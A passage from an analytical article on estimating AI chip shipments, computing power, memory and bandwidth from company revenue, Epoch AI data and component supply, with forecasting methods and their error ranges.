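- Some may have come from the L40, a cheaper data-center GPU that the model leaves out. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023, so this could explain only a small part.
- Software and cloud rental may have brought in more than the 1% to 4% that the model allows.
- Some of the revenue may belong to the A100 or to Blackwell.

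Moving revenue from Hopper to Blackwell would reduce both errors. The model undercounts Blackwells by 460,000, worth about $18 billion at its average price of $39,000. Moving that amount would leave Hopper with $108 billion, much closer to Huang's figure.

But there isn't enough Hopper revenue to move. Epoch AI's table has about 707,000 H100s and H200s for January to October 2025, worth $18 billion at the model's price for that year. Moving enough revenue would require Nvidia to have sold no Hoppers outside China in 2025, but its executives described Hopper sales as rising during the year. Little revenue could be moved in late 2024 either, when Nvidia gave a figure for Blackwell's revenue.

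Blackwell prices must therefore explain part of the gap. The model's Blackwell revenue is about $100 billion, or $33,000 for each of 3 million GPUs. That is at the bottom of the B200's price range and well below the B300's. Nvidia may have sold more of the cheaper versions than Epoch AI assumed, including the B100 and single B200s outside the big racks. The most likely explanation seems to be a lower Blackwell price combined with a modest shift of revenue.

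Another Nvidia remark suggests the model undercounts Blackwells. Nvidia said that by April 2025 large cloud companies were installing almost 1,000 of the 72-GPU racks a week. Thirteen weeks at that pace would be about 940,000 GPUs, while the model has about 650,000 for April to June. This is weak evidence because Nvidia may have picked a good week, but it agrees with Huang's total.

The next table applies the specifications to Epoch AI's counts through October 26, 2025. For Hopper, the low memory figures assume every chip was an H100, and the high figures assume every chip was an H200.

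| Chip | Units | H100e | HBM (million GB) | Bandwidth (million TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 4.31 million | 4.3 million | 344–607 | 14–21 |
| B200 | 1.60 million | 4.0 million | 308 | 13 |
| B300 | 0.94 million | 2.4 million | 270 | 7.5 |

If Huang's 3 million and Epoch AI's mix of B200s and B300s are both right, Blackwell's memory totals about 680 million GB instead of 578 million. The difference of about 100 million GB is less than half the range left by the unknown mix of H100s and H200s.

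### Where revenue misleads

Revenue is hardest to interpret in quarters when two chip generations sell together. At 2025 prices, a billion dollars buys about 39,000 Hoppers or about 27,000 B200s. If an analyst attributes a billion dollars of B200 revenue to Hopper, the chip count will be 12,000 too high and the computing power 29,000 H100e too low. The memory error depends on which Hoppers the analyst assumes. The B200s hold 5.2 million GB, while the Hoppers would hold 5.5 million GB if they were all H200s and 3.1 million GB if they were all H100s.

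Revenue from server parts other than GPUs inflates the chip count in every quarter. In one breakdown, an eight-GPU H100 server was priced 38% above its GPUs alone. Nvidia sold most of its Hoppers to companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which built the servers. According to a 2023 article, Nvidia's own servers made up about 20% of its data-center revenue. On those figures, those parts made up 20% × 0.38 ÷ 1.38, or about 5.5%, of data-center revenue. The share is probably higher for Blackwell because Nvidia designs the whole rack, so an analyst can't simply apply the Hopper correction to it.

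More memory per chip can raise revenue even if the number of chips sold stays the same. The H200 has 61 GB more HBM than the H100. Epoch AI puts the cost of HBM at $10 to $20 per GB, so the extra memory costs about $1,000. At a 75% gross margin, that adds about $4,000 to the selling price. By the same calculation, the B300's extra memory, roughly 100 GB more than the B200's, adds about $6,000 to its price.

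A general rise in memory prices would have the same effect on a chip that hasn't changed. If HBM went from $15 to $30 per GB, the 288 GB on a B300 would cost $4,320 more. If Nvidia passed on only that increase, the chip's price would rise by 10%, from about $43,000 to $47,300. If it kept a 75% margin, the price would rise by about $17,000, or 40%. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 73.4% for the October 2025 quarter, so the larger increase is a realistic possibility. An analyst who left the old price in the model would count 10% to 40% too many chips and overestimate their total memory by the same percentage.

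The annual report of Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, gives both units and revenue, so it can be used to measure the error from relying on an old price. Cambricon sold 117,436 chips in 2025. Epoch AI subtracted about 7,200 small chips meant for edge devices and divided revenue by the remaining Siyuan 590s, about 110,200 chips, to get an average price of 58,760 yuan. The same calculation for 2024 gave 46,560 yuan. Using the 2024 price for 2025 would have given 139,000 chips, 26% too many. The price rose even though the chip was the same. In 2024 Cambricon had depended on one large buyer, which probably received a discount. In 2025 it had more buyers, and the US ban on H20 exports had removed a competitor.

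### Companies that disclose less

AMD publishes data-center revenue, but the figure combines its Instinct AI chips with ordinary server processors. Its main disclosure about Instinct alone is that revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI could only narrow Instinct's share of data-center revenue to between 25% and 40%, or $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion. That range is proportionally wider than the range of prices for a B300, and the analyst still has to divide the revenue among several Instinct models.

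Epoch AI's estimate for Google's TPUs starts from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom had $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in fiscal 2024, and its executives said that custom AI processors made up 65% to 70% of this revenue, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Meta, the other main customer, reported spending $987 million with Broadcom, which it disclosed only because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. That leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. In 2025 Broadcom's AI chip revenue grew to about $20 billion, and Epoch AI estimates Google's share at around $12 billion.

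TPUs had no market price while Google was the only buyer, so Epoch AI estimates one by adding up the costs of the logic die, HBM, TSMC's packaging, power components, assembly and testing, then applying Broadcom's gross margin. For the TPU v7, these costs total $4,600 to $5,500. Broadcom's margin is probably about 60% (plausibly 50% to 65%), which gives a median price of $12,000. Outside estimates for the v7 range from $8,000 to $13,000. At $8,000, the same revenue would imply 50% more chips than at Epoch AI's median.

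The timing of the switch to each new TPU matters even more. According to Epoch AI's sources, Broadcom's suppliers switch from one TPU to the next almost at once, whereas Nvidia's generations overlap for a long time. At Epoch AI's median prices, a billion dollars buys about 74,000 H100e of the TPU v5e but 226,000 H100e of its successor, the v6e. Placing the switch a quarter too late would therefore leave out two-thirds of that quarter's computing power. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions about these switches and about Broadcom's margins, which raised its estimate of TPU units by 5% and of their computing power by 36%.

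Amazon does not report separate revenue for its chips, so Epoch AI at first estimated the company's Trainium2 stock from satellite images of two data centers and reports about who used the chips. It arrived at about 2.5 million chips by the end of 2025 and said in the table's notes that it was relatively confident the total exceeded 2 million. In February 2026 Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed," and the next month Epoch AI cut its estimate to that figure.

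The correction removed about 0.7 million H100e, a few percent of the world total, but it cut the estimate for Amazon's main chip by 44%. The new figure is still ambiguous because "landed" could mean delivered or already running, and Amazon spoke five weeks after the end of the year. The announcement also doesn't include arrival dates, so Epoch AI spreads the chips over 2024 and 2025 using an analyst's chart of production.

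Huawei has no revenue model at all, and Epoch AI combines other analysts' unit estimates, which for 2025 ranged from 200,000 to about 800,000.

The loss of precision shows in Epoch AI's January 2026 estimates for July to September 2025:

| Chip | Units | 90% interval | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 541,000 | 461,000–638,000 | 1.4 |
| Google TPU v6e | 729,000 | 563,000–921,000 | 1.6 |
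| AMD MI350X | 36,000 | 27,000–47,000 | 1.7 |
| Google TPU v7 | 51,000 | 24,000–78,000 | 3.3 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 575,000 | none | |

Omitting an interval for Trainium2 was justified, because Epoch AI's later model implies only about 325,000 chips for that quarter. The TPU v7's interval is wide mostly because the chip is new. Like the Blackwell miss, this suggests that counts are least reliable for the chips that will soon matter most.

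### The totals and the first Rubin sales

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (2026) reported that the database counted more than 15 million H100e at its launch in January 2026. At full power, those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, excluding the additional power that servers and buildings need. That count included Nvidia's sales only through October 26. By July 2026, Epoch AI put the total through the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e, with more than half of it sold in 2025. The total omits several smaller chip families, including Meta's and Microsoft's own chips and Intel's Gaudi. Epoch AI thinks the omitted chips make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

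The database's latest update came on November 24, 2026, in a year when TPUs had grown especially fast. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) estimates that third-quarter shipments jumped to about 800,000 chips. Dividing computing power by units gives about 2.1 H100e per chip in the second quarter and 2.5 in the third. A TPU v7 counts as 2.3 H100e, so even a quarter of only v7 shipments would average less than 2.5. Rounding could account for the difference, but a newer chip probably contributed. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported that Broadcom had begun production shipments of the TPU 8i.

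Broadcom's accounts make the estimate plausible. Its AI chip revenue was $8.4 billion in the first fiscal quarter of 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom AI revenue surges in fiscal first quarter* (2026). It was $16.7 billion in the third, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026). If custom processors still made up 65% to 70% of that revenue, they brought in $10.9 billion to $11.7 billion in the third quarter. At the v7's median price, 800,000 TPUs would cost $9.6 billion, leaving $1 billion to $2 billion for Broadcom's other customers. This is only a rough check because the fiscal and calendar quarters don't match.

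This calculation will also become harder to repeat. Broadcom started shipping OpenAI's first chip during the same quarter, and Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reported growing shipments of Meta's chips and of TPUs for Anthropic. Google is no longer the only TPU buyer, and SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* put Anthropic's demand alone at 1 million TPUs or more. SemiAnalysis also expected Google to sell whole systems to outside customers, in which case TPU revenue, too, would include server parts.

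Nvidia had recognized no Rubin revenue by the end of its July 2026 fiscal quarter, according to Epoch AI. It sold $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in the following quarter, the first revenue figure available for estimating Rubin chip counts. Dividing that by the B300's price of about $43,000 gives 465,000 GPUs, or about 4.1 million H100e and 134 million GB of memory.

That is almost certainly too many. The Korean press report of 72,000 Rubin GPUs a month was for December, when production should have been higher than in the first months of shipping. Even three months at that rate would produce only 216,000 GPUs, with 1.9 million H100e of compute and 62 million GB of memory. Revenue per GPU would then be about $93,000, more than twice the assumed price of a B300. Nvidia sells Rubin in complete racks, so some of that revenue is for processors, switches and other parts, and some may reflect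 more expensive memory. Until Nvidia discloses a unit count or buyers disclose what they pay per rack, unit estimates for Rubin's first quarter can differ by a factor of two even when they use the same revenue.

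## Fitting growth rates to shipments, and how the error grows

To turn quarterly chip counts into a forecast, analysts usually fit an exponential curve, as with chip specifications, and extend it. With S for sales and t for time in years, the regression line is:

ln S = a + b × t

As before, the yearly growth factor is e^b.

For example, adding up all the chips in the table Epoch AI published with its January 2026 estimate gives total quarterly sales of 0.92, 1.12, 1.36, 1.90, 2.72, 3.05 and 3.89 million H100e from the start of 2024 to September 2025. The fitted slope is 1.00, so the growth factor is e^1.00, or 2.7 a year.

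The standard error of the slope depends on how far the points scatter around the line and how long a period they cover:

standard error of b = s ÷ √Σ(t − t̄)²

Here s is the typical distance of a point from the line, about 0.066 (roughly 7%), and t̄ is the average date. The standard error is 0.05. With seven points, a 90% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 0.90 to 1.10, which corresponds to a growth factor of 2.5 to 3.0.

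The sum under the root grows roughly with the cube of the number of quarters, so for the same scatter, halving the window makes the slope nearly three times as uncertain. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how fast the computing power used to train notable AI models was growing. Data from 2010 to May 2024 gave a growth factor of 4.1 a year, with an interval of 3.7 to 4.6. The shorter window, from February 2022 onward, gave a similar factor of 4.4, but with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8.

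### Seven months or nine

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that AI computing capacity had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every 7 months (6 to 8). A revision by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, dated October 29, 2026 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, put growth since 2024 at a factor of 2.5 a year, or a doubling every 9 months. Epoch AI estimated that capacity grew by a factor of roughly 6 in 2023, a surge that followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and was led by Nvidia's new H100.

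The regression behind the January headline used the H100e sold in each quarter, although the headline refers to "total available computing capacity," which sounds like the installed stock. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* defines the 2.5 in the same way, so the two estimates measure the same thing over different periods. The stock grew at different rates, with the running total of H100e in the January table growing 5.6-fold in 2023 and 4.4-fold in 2024.

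Refitting the January table shows how much depends on the choice of quarters.

| Data fitted | Growth factor a year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Published January estimate | 3.3 | 2.7–4.1 |
| All companies, January 2022 to September 2025 | 3.9 | 3.6–4.2 |
| The same, plus the unfinished last quarter of 2025 | 3.4 | 2.9–4.0 |
| Nvidia and Google only, January 2022 to September 2025 | 3.5 | 3.3–3.8 |
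| All companies, January 2024 to September 2025 | 2.7 | 2.5–3.0 |

Starting the fit in 2024 gives 2.7 without any new data, so the change of window explains 70% to 80% of the gap on a logarithmic scale, depending on whether the gap is measured from the published 3.3 or the refitted 3.9. The rest must come from the quarters added during 2026 and from revisions to earlier quarters, such as the large cut to Amazon's Trainium2 figures.

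Fitting only the complete quarters gives 3.9, but the published figure is 3.3. The last quarter of 2025 may explain the difference, because the table had only about a month of Nvidia and Google sales for it and none from AMD. Treating it as a full quarter lowers the result to 3.4 and widens the interval. Epoch AI doesn't specify which quarters it fitted, so this is only a guess.

Incomplete coverage, by contrast, raises the growth estimate. The data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei start in 2024, so their chips enter the total all at once. Epoch AI judged the effect minimal because these companies made less than 10% of chips at that point, but they account for 25% of the H100e in its table for the first quarter of 2024. The later cut to Amazon's figures would reduce that share. Leaving out all three companies lowers the growth factor since 2022 from 3.9 to 3.5.

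The intervals in the first and last refits, 3.6 to 4.2 and 2.5 to 3.0, don't overlap. Each interval assumes that one straight line describes its whole period and that the quarters scatter around it independently. Neither assumption holds for the period since 2022. All eight quarters from April 2023 to March 2025 lie above the line, and most of the quarters before and after them lie below it.

These intervals also don't account for errors in the underlying counts. Raising every Blackwell estimate by 18% to match Nvidia's own count would increase the growth factor since 2024 from 2.7 to about 2.95, almost the top of its interval.

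### Is growth still slowing?

Epoch AI found some evidence that growth slowed further after 2024, but it was not statistically significant and could also reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin sales began.

A simple test for slowing is to add a squared term to the line:

ln S = a + b × t + c × t²

A negative c means growth is slowing. For the seven quarters in the January table, c is very close to zero, so whatever evidence of slowing Epoch AI found must have come mainly from later or revised data.

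However, seven quarters are too few to detect even a severe slowdown. At the negative end of the 90% interval for c, the yearly growth factor would have fallen from about 4.2 at the start of 2024 to about 1.75 by September 2025, and the test can't rule that out. The October revision had about three more quarters of Nvidia's results, which help, but a finding of "not significant" still mostly reflects how short the series is.

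For the next year, 2.5 is a better starting point than 3.3, since the surge of 2023 had causes that are unlikely to recur in the same form. But an analyst who starts the fit in 2024 has already seen the surge end, and no regression interval accounts for that choice. The rate may change again, as the rate in Moore's law did early on. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* recounts that the number of components on a chip doubled every year at first and every two years later. Over a decade, the first rate gives 1,024-fold growth and the second 32-fold.

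### What three years do to an error

If the estimated slope is off by d, the logarithm of the forecast is off by d × h after h years, so modest differences in the growth rate lead to large differences in the forecast. From a start of 3.9 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025, quarterly sales would reach about 61 million H100e three years later if they grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, 140 million at 3.3, and 270 million at 4.1 (16, 36 and 69 times the starting level).

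The January interval of 2.7 to 4.1 spans a factor of 1.5 after one year, 3.5 after three and 8 after five.

Even this understates the uncertainty, because the regression assumes that sales always return to the trend line after an unusually good quarter. Part of the increase may last. A new packaging plant, for example, raises output for years.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a model in which every shock lasts. They studied the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and DRAM to milk and polyester. Their model is a random walk with drift:

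y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average change per step (the drift), and n is a random shock. The forecast starts from the latest value, not from a fitted line, and adds μ for each step. The estimate of μ depends only on the first and last values in the sample, because the values between them cancel out.

The error of such a forecast has two sources. Random shocks accumulate, and the estimate of μ is itself wrong by some amount that every step repeats. If K is the typical size of one shock, m the number of past changes in the sample and τ the number of steps ahead, the expected squared error is:

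K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from new shocks and the second from the error in μ. They are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. Beyond that, the error in μ dominates. (The full formula has another correction because K, too, is an estimate.)

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond fitted the model to each six-year window of past data and forecast up to 20 years ahead from the end of each window, making 6,391 forecasts. The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicted, but they were about twice as large as it predicted. The model matched them once it allowed for autocorrelation, the tendency of a good or bad year to be followed by another of the same kind.

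The simpler version, without autocorrelation, gives the following multiples of sales when applied to the seven quarterly totals since 2024. The first column of ranges includes only the regression's error in the slope.

| Horizon | Regression: central figure and 90% range | Random walk: central figure and 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.7 (2.5–3.0) | 2.6 (1.6–4.2) |
| 2 years | 7.4 (6.0–9.1) | 6.8 (3.0–15) |
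| 3 years | 20 (15–27) | 18 (5.8–54) |
| 5 years | 149 (90–247) | 120 (21–680) |

The regression and the random walk give nearly the same central projections, but after three years the regression's range spans less than a factor of two and the random walk's spans more than a factor of nine. Because the sample has only six quarterly changes, error in the estimated drift makes up the larger part of the random walk's forecast error beyond 18 months.

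The random walk was designed for yearly costs, and chip sales may behave differently. A lull before Rubin is the kind of shock that should reverse, which would make the random walk's range too wide, but autocorrelation would widen it further. Farmer and Lafond also found that fast-changing technologies tend to have large shocks, so the fairly steady growth since 2024 may be partly luck. The wider range seems safer for horizons beyond a year or so.

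More history doesn't necessarily narrow the range. Across the 53 technologies, longer samples gave better forecasts, at least up to the 16 yearly changes that most of the comparison covered. But a random walk fitted to AI chip sales since the second quarter of 2022 gives 40-fold growth over three years, with a range of about 8-fold to 200-fold. The longer sample reduces the error in μ but also includes the 2023 surge, which doubles the estimate of K.

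The results for DRAM are a reason to be especially cautious about memory forecasts. Farmer and Lafond had 37 years of DRAM data, far more than anyone has for AI chips. Over that period, the logarithm of DRAM's cost fell by an average of 0.45 a year, a drop of about 36%. The typical yearly shock was 0.38, almost as large as the trend. Based on those figures, the central forecast is that DRAM's cost in five years will be about a tenth of today's, with a 90% range from about 2% to 49% of today's cost.

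### Time or production

Time may also be the wrong variable to extrapolate. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six proposed laws of how technology costs fall, using data on 62 technologies. Under the generalized form of Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time, whatever companies do. Under Wright's law (1936), cost falls as a power of cumulative production, so progress comes from making more units. Goddard's law uses yearly production instead, with progress coming from economies of scale. The other three laws combine or delay these effects.

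Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. A law that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between laws. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law made a large error, the other usually made a similar one.

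The reason is that production usually grows exponentially as well. Suppose cumulative production x grows as e^(gt) and cost falls as x^(−w). Then cost falls as e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with a rate of w × g. As long as g is constant, the data can't show which law is right.

If production slows, Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts. AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year, and their cumulative computing power tripled in 2025. If both rates were steady, the exponent in Wright's law would be w = ln 1.49 ÷ ln 3, or about 0.36. If cumulative computing power later grew by only 50% a year, Wright's law would predict that performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5^0.36, or about 16% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 49%. Nobody has tested which forecast is right for AI chips, since their production has never slowed for long. A forecaster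 who assumes that sales slow but performance per dollar keeps growing at the same rate is implicitly choosing Moore's law.

Nagy and colleagues also measured how errors grow. Using data through 2009, they forecast the cost of solar electricity, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2020 and 0.4 to 11 cents for 2030. The top of the range is four times the bottom for 2020 and almost 28 times for 2030.

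### Why running totals look so smooth

Charts of AI computing power often show a running total, which makes growth look steadier than it is. If quarterly sales grow 2.5x a year, the latest quarter is only about 20% of everything sold. A 30% drop in that quarter's sales would lower the total by 6%. If sales stopped growing, the total would still rise by about 80% over the following year.

Running totals also make a regression look more precise than it is. Each total contains all the earlier sales, so neighboring points share most of their data and most of their errors. If a regression treats the points as independent, it counts the same evidence many times.

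An older estimate by Epoch AI shows the effect. It put the growth in computing power of installed Nvidia chips since 2019 at a factor of 2.3 a year, with a narrow 90% interval of 2.2 to 2.5. Epoch AI started with a database of known data centers, which accounted for only about 20% of Nvidia's data-center revenue. It scaled this up to cover the rest, assuming the missing data centers had the same mix of chips. It then subtracted failed chips, assuming an average life of five years, and fitted an exponential to the total.

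The interval came from repeating the calculation 500 times with random samples of the known data centers. Changing the assumed life to three or nine years left the growth factor at 2.3, but the year-end totals grew unevenly, by 2.5-fold in 2020, 2.4-fold in 2021, 2.6-fold in 2022, 1.7-fold in 2023 and 2.7-fold in 2024. Growth was slowest in 2023, although quarterly sales grew about sixfold that year according to the newer data.

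The older estimate seems to have missed much of the early growth in Hopper sales. It put the installed stock at the end of 2023 at the equivalent of about 460,000 H100s. The older method assumed a three-month delay between sale and installation, so the matching figure in the January 2026 table is sales through the end of September that year, which were about 600,000 H100s and H800s (a version for China). A year later the two counts were close, at about 3.0 million and 3.1 million. The older series was therefore fairly accurate about the size of the stock in 2024, but it was a poor guide to when growth sped up.

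Even quarterly figures can be smoother than actual sales, because Epoch AI spreads sales evenly over each fiscal quarter, and sometimes over half a year or a year. In the January table, Trainium2 sales are 125,000 in every quarter of 2024, then 425,000 in each of the next two quarters and 575,000 in each of the two after that. Smoothing makes the scatter around a fitted line too small, so the regression's interval is too narrow.

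### Total memory bandwidth

The same methods can be used to estimate memory bandwidth. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that AI chips shipped since 2022 had a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million TB/s, growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. At full speed, the chips together could read a 1.6 TB model about 44 million times a second.

The calculation multiplies each quarter's shipments by the bandwidth of each chip. For most chips that is simple, but Nvidia's unknown mix of H100s and H200s is an obstacle. Epoch AI estimated the mix with an S-curve, the usual shape when a new product replaces an old one:

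H200 share = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

The share starts near zero, rises fastest at time t₀ and levels off at L. The constant k sets how fast it rises. Epoch AI chose curves that agreed with six pieces of evidence.

| What the curve should match | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| H200s produced by the start of 2026 | About 2 million | A US rule limiting exports to China to half of US sales; press reports of up to 1 million chips for China and 700,000 in inventory |
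| H200 share of Hoppers, April–June 2024 | About 5% | TrendForce's report that mass production began late in the quarter |
| July–September 2024 | About 25% | TrendForce's remark that the H200's share was still limited |
| October–December 2024 | About 55% | TrendForce's forecast that the H200 would become Nvidia's main product; Blackwell delays |
| January–March 2025 | About 85% | TrendForce's forecast that the H100 would phase out |
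| Hoppers sold outside China through October 2025 | About 4 million | Jensen Huang's figure |

Epoch AI did the fitting with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation with many random inputs. Each run drew a possible curve and possible shipment figures. Epoch AI gave more weight to runs that came closer to the six values, then took weighted medians and 90% intervals. For example, a curve that implied 3 million H200s would get less weight than one that implied 1.9 million.

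The six values are weaker evidence than six independent measurements would be. The four shares rest largely on remarks by one research firm, TrendForce, which Epoch AI had to convert from phrases into percentages. Two of the shares come from the same September 2024 forecast. Huang's figure constrains the number of Hoppers but not the mix.

Still, they fit together well. Applying the four shares to the January table's shipments, and counting every later Hopper as an H200, gives 1.26 million H200s by late October 2025, close to the 1.3 million left after subtracting the reported inventory from 2 million.

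This greatly reduces the uncertainty about Hopper memory. The table's 4.31 million Hoppers include 1.26 million H200s, so all the Hoppers together have about 420 million GB of memory and about 16 million TB/s of bandwidth. If the mix were unknown, the capacity could be anywhere from 344 million to 607 million GB. An error of 300,000 in the H200 count would change the capacity by only 18 million GB.

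Some chips come in versions with different memory, so Epoch AI also tested how much the results depend on which version is used. Choosing among the known versions at random gave 90% ranges of 68 to 75 million TB/s for the total and 4.0 to 4.5 for the yearly growth factor. These ranges don't include errors in the number of chips shipped. Most of Epoch AI's intervals for that number span a factor of about two, so the uncertainty about the total must be larger than the plus or minus 5% from version choice alone.

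Bandwidth and computing power appear to have grown at about the same rate when measured the same way. The growth factor of 4.1 a year for bandwidth appears to be for a running total that starts from zero in 2022, while the factors of 3.3 and 2.5 for computing power are for quarterly sales. The running total of computing power rose from about 0.28 million H100e at the end of 2022 to about 20 million at the end of 2025, which is also a factor of about 4.1 a year.

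## Component supply: wafers, packaging and memory stacks

A trend line can rise forever, but factories can only make so many chips. Each AI chip needs logic dies, space on a packaging line and several stacks of HBM, and a surplus of one part does nothing to relieve a shortage of another. For a single chip design:

maximum output = the smallest value, across all parts, of (supply of the part ÷ amount needed per chip)

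Making more of one chip can leave fewer parts for another. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, calculates what Nvidia would give up by making H200s for China if HBM supply were fixed. An H200 uses six stacks and a B200 uses eight of the same kind, so the memory in 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s, which together would have 1.7 times the computing power of the H200s.

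Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (May 2026) presents a model of which parts are scarce. The model estimates the world's supply of advanced logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM in each quarter of 2024 and 2025, and how much of each component went into chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

### Estimating the supply

The wafer estimate starts from TSMC's wafer revenue for each manufacturing process. Blackwell chips use the 5-nanometer family of processes, while Rubin and the TPU v7 use the newer 3-nanometer family.

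wafers = revenue from the process ÷ price per wafer

TSMC (2025) reported total revenue of $33.1 billion for July to September 2025, with 3 nm making up 23% of wafer revenue and 5 nm 37%. Epoch AI puts the 3 nm revenue at $6.64 billion, which comes to 332,000 wafers at $20,000 each, or 302,000 to 391,000 across its price range of $17,000 to $22,000. The same calculation for 5 nm gives 617,000 wafers. TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's capacity for these processes, so dividing the combined 3 nm and 5 nm total by 0.9 gives a world supply of about 1.05 million wafers for the quarter.

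For CoWoS, Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates of how many wafers a month TSMC's lines could handle at the end of each year: 13,000 to 16,000 in 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 in 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 in 2025. It draws a straight line between these points. The midpoints for 2024 and 2025 average about 54,000 a month, or 645,000 wafers for the whole of 2025. (These are packaging wafers, which carry the wiring between dies and memory. They are separate from the logic wafers.)

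For HBM, Epoch AI works from one supplier to the whole market:

HBM market = a supplier's HBM revenue ÷ its share of the market

SK Hynix said that HBM made up 40% of its DRAM revenue in the last quarter of 2024, and Micron reported HBM revenue of nearly $2 billion in its fourth fiscal quarter of 2025. The market shares come from the research firm Counterpoint, and small errors in them change the estimated size of the HBM market. If Micron's share was 21%, $2 billion implies a quarterly market of $9.5 billion, but a share of 19% would imply $10.5 billion.

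Epoch AI then checks its quarterly estimates against annual totals from Micron of $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025. The estimates rise from $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $7.5 billion in the fourth, dip to $6.5 billion, and reach $11.2 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025.

### From chips to parts

Epoch AI takes the number of chips from its sales database and converts it into parts:

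logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM in dollars = chips × GB per chip × price per GB ÷ packaging yield

Yield is the fraction of dies or packages that work. Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because when a package fails, its dies and memory are usually lost too. Die yields at these processes are typically 50% to 85%, and are lower for larger dies. Epoch AI assumes packaging yields of 95% to 99% for the simpler version of CoWoS, and somewhat lower yields for the more complex version that Blackwell uses. According to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026), packaging yields had passed 98% by May 2026, so there is little left to gain from improving them.

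Suppose the whole industry had made only one type of chip in 2025, with two large 5 nm dies and 288 GB of memory, much like Nvidia's B300. Suppose also that each logic wafer holds 60 dies, of which 70% work, and that each CoWoS wafer holds 15 packages, of which 95% work. These round numbers are illustrative, but they give a sense of the limits on supply.

The memory limit depends on the price per GB. At $20, a $35 billion market represents 1.75 billion GB, enough for about 6 million chips before packaging losses. At $10, it represents 3.5 billion GB, enough for about 12 million.

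| Part | World supply in 2025 | Chips it could support, after losses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nm logic wafers | 2.4 million wafers | 48 million |
| CoWoS packaging | 645,000 wafers | 9.2 million |
| HBM at $20 per GB | 1.75 billion GB | 5.8 million |
| HBM at $10 per GB | 3.5 billion GB | 11.5 million |

Logic wafers are clearly not the limit here, although AI companies would have had to take every 5 nm wafer from other customers to reach 48 million chips. The table doesn't show whether memory or packaging runs out first, because that depends on the price of memory. Memory runs out first at $20 per GB, but packaging does at $10. Uncertainty about the price alone doubles the range for memory.

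Sean (2026), in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*, reported TrendForce's forecasts of HBM prices: $1.67 per gigabit in 2026 and $3.70 in 2027 (about $13 and $30 per gigabyte). At these prices, dividing 2027 revenue by the 2026 price would overstate the amount of memory produced by more than a factor of two. For the wider memory market, 鉅亨網's *記憶體均價恐暴漲268%！AI狂潮推升半導體市場直衝1.7兆美元* (2026) reported a forecast that revenue would roughly quadruple in 2026 while the number of bits shipped rose by only 8%.

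### Matching sales to production

Manufacturers use the components weeks before the finished chip is sold. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC completes the logic wafer about 10 weeks before the sale, and that packaging begins about eight weeks before the sale, when the HBM is already on hand.

If Nvidia sells chips evenly over a 13-week quarter, the chips it sells in the first 10 weeks contain logic from the previous quarter. Epoch AI therefore assigns 10/13, or 77%, of a quarter's logic wafers to the quarter before. For packaging and memory, the equivalent period is eight weeks, so the share would be 8/13, or 62%, which Epoch AI rounds up to two-thirds.

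These lags are rough. Epoch AI's ranges are 8 to 14 weeks for logic, 6 to 10 for packaging and 8 to 16 for HBM, and its *FAQ* gives 12 weeks for logic instead of 10. In a separate calculation for 2025, Epoch AI used 16 weeks for logic and different assumptions about unfinished chips. It found that the four designers had used over 90% of both HBM and CoWoS, and about 12% of advanced logic. The main model gives 90% for HBM, 87% for CoWoS and 10% for logic. The annual shares are therefore similar in both calculations, but a difference of three or four percentage points between two components is too small to show which was scarcer.

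### How the bottleneck moved

| Part | Nvidia, 2024 | Nvidia, 2025 | All four designers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | 5.4% | 7.4% | about 10% |
| CoWoS packaging | 53.4% | 58.5% | about 87% |
| HBM (by value) | 45.6% | 69.3% | about 90% |

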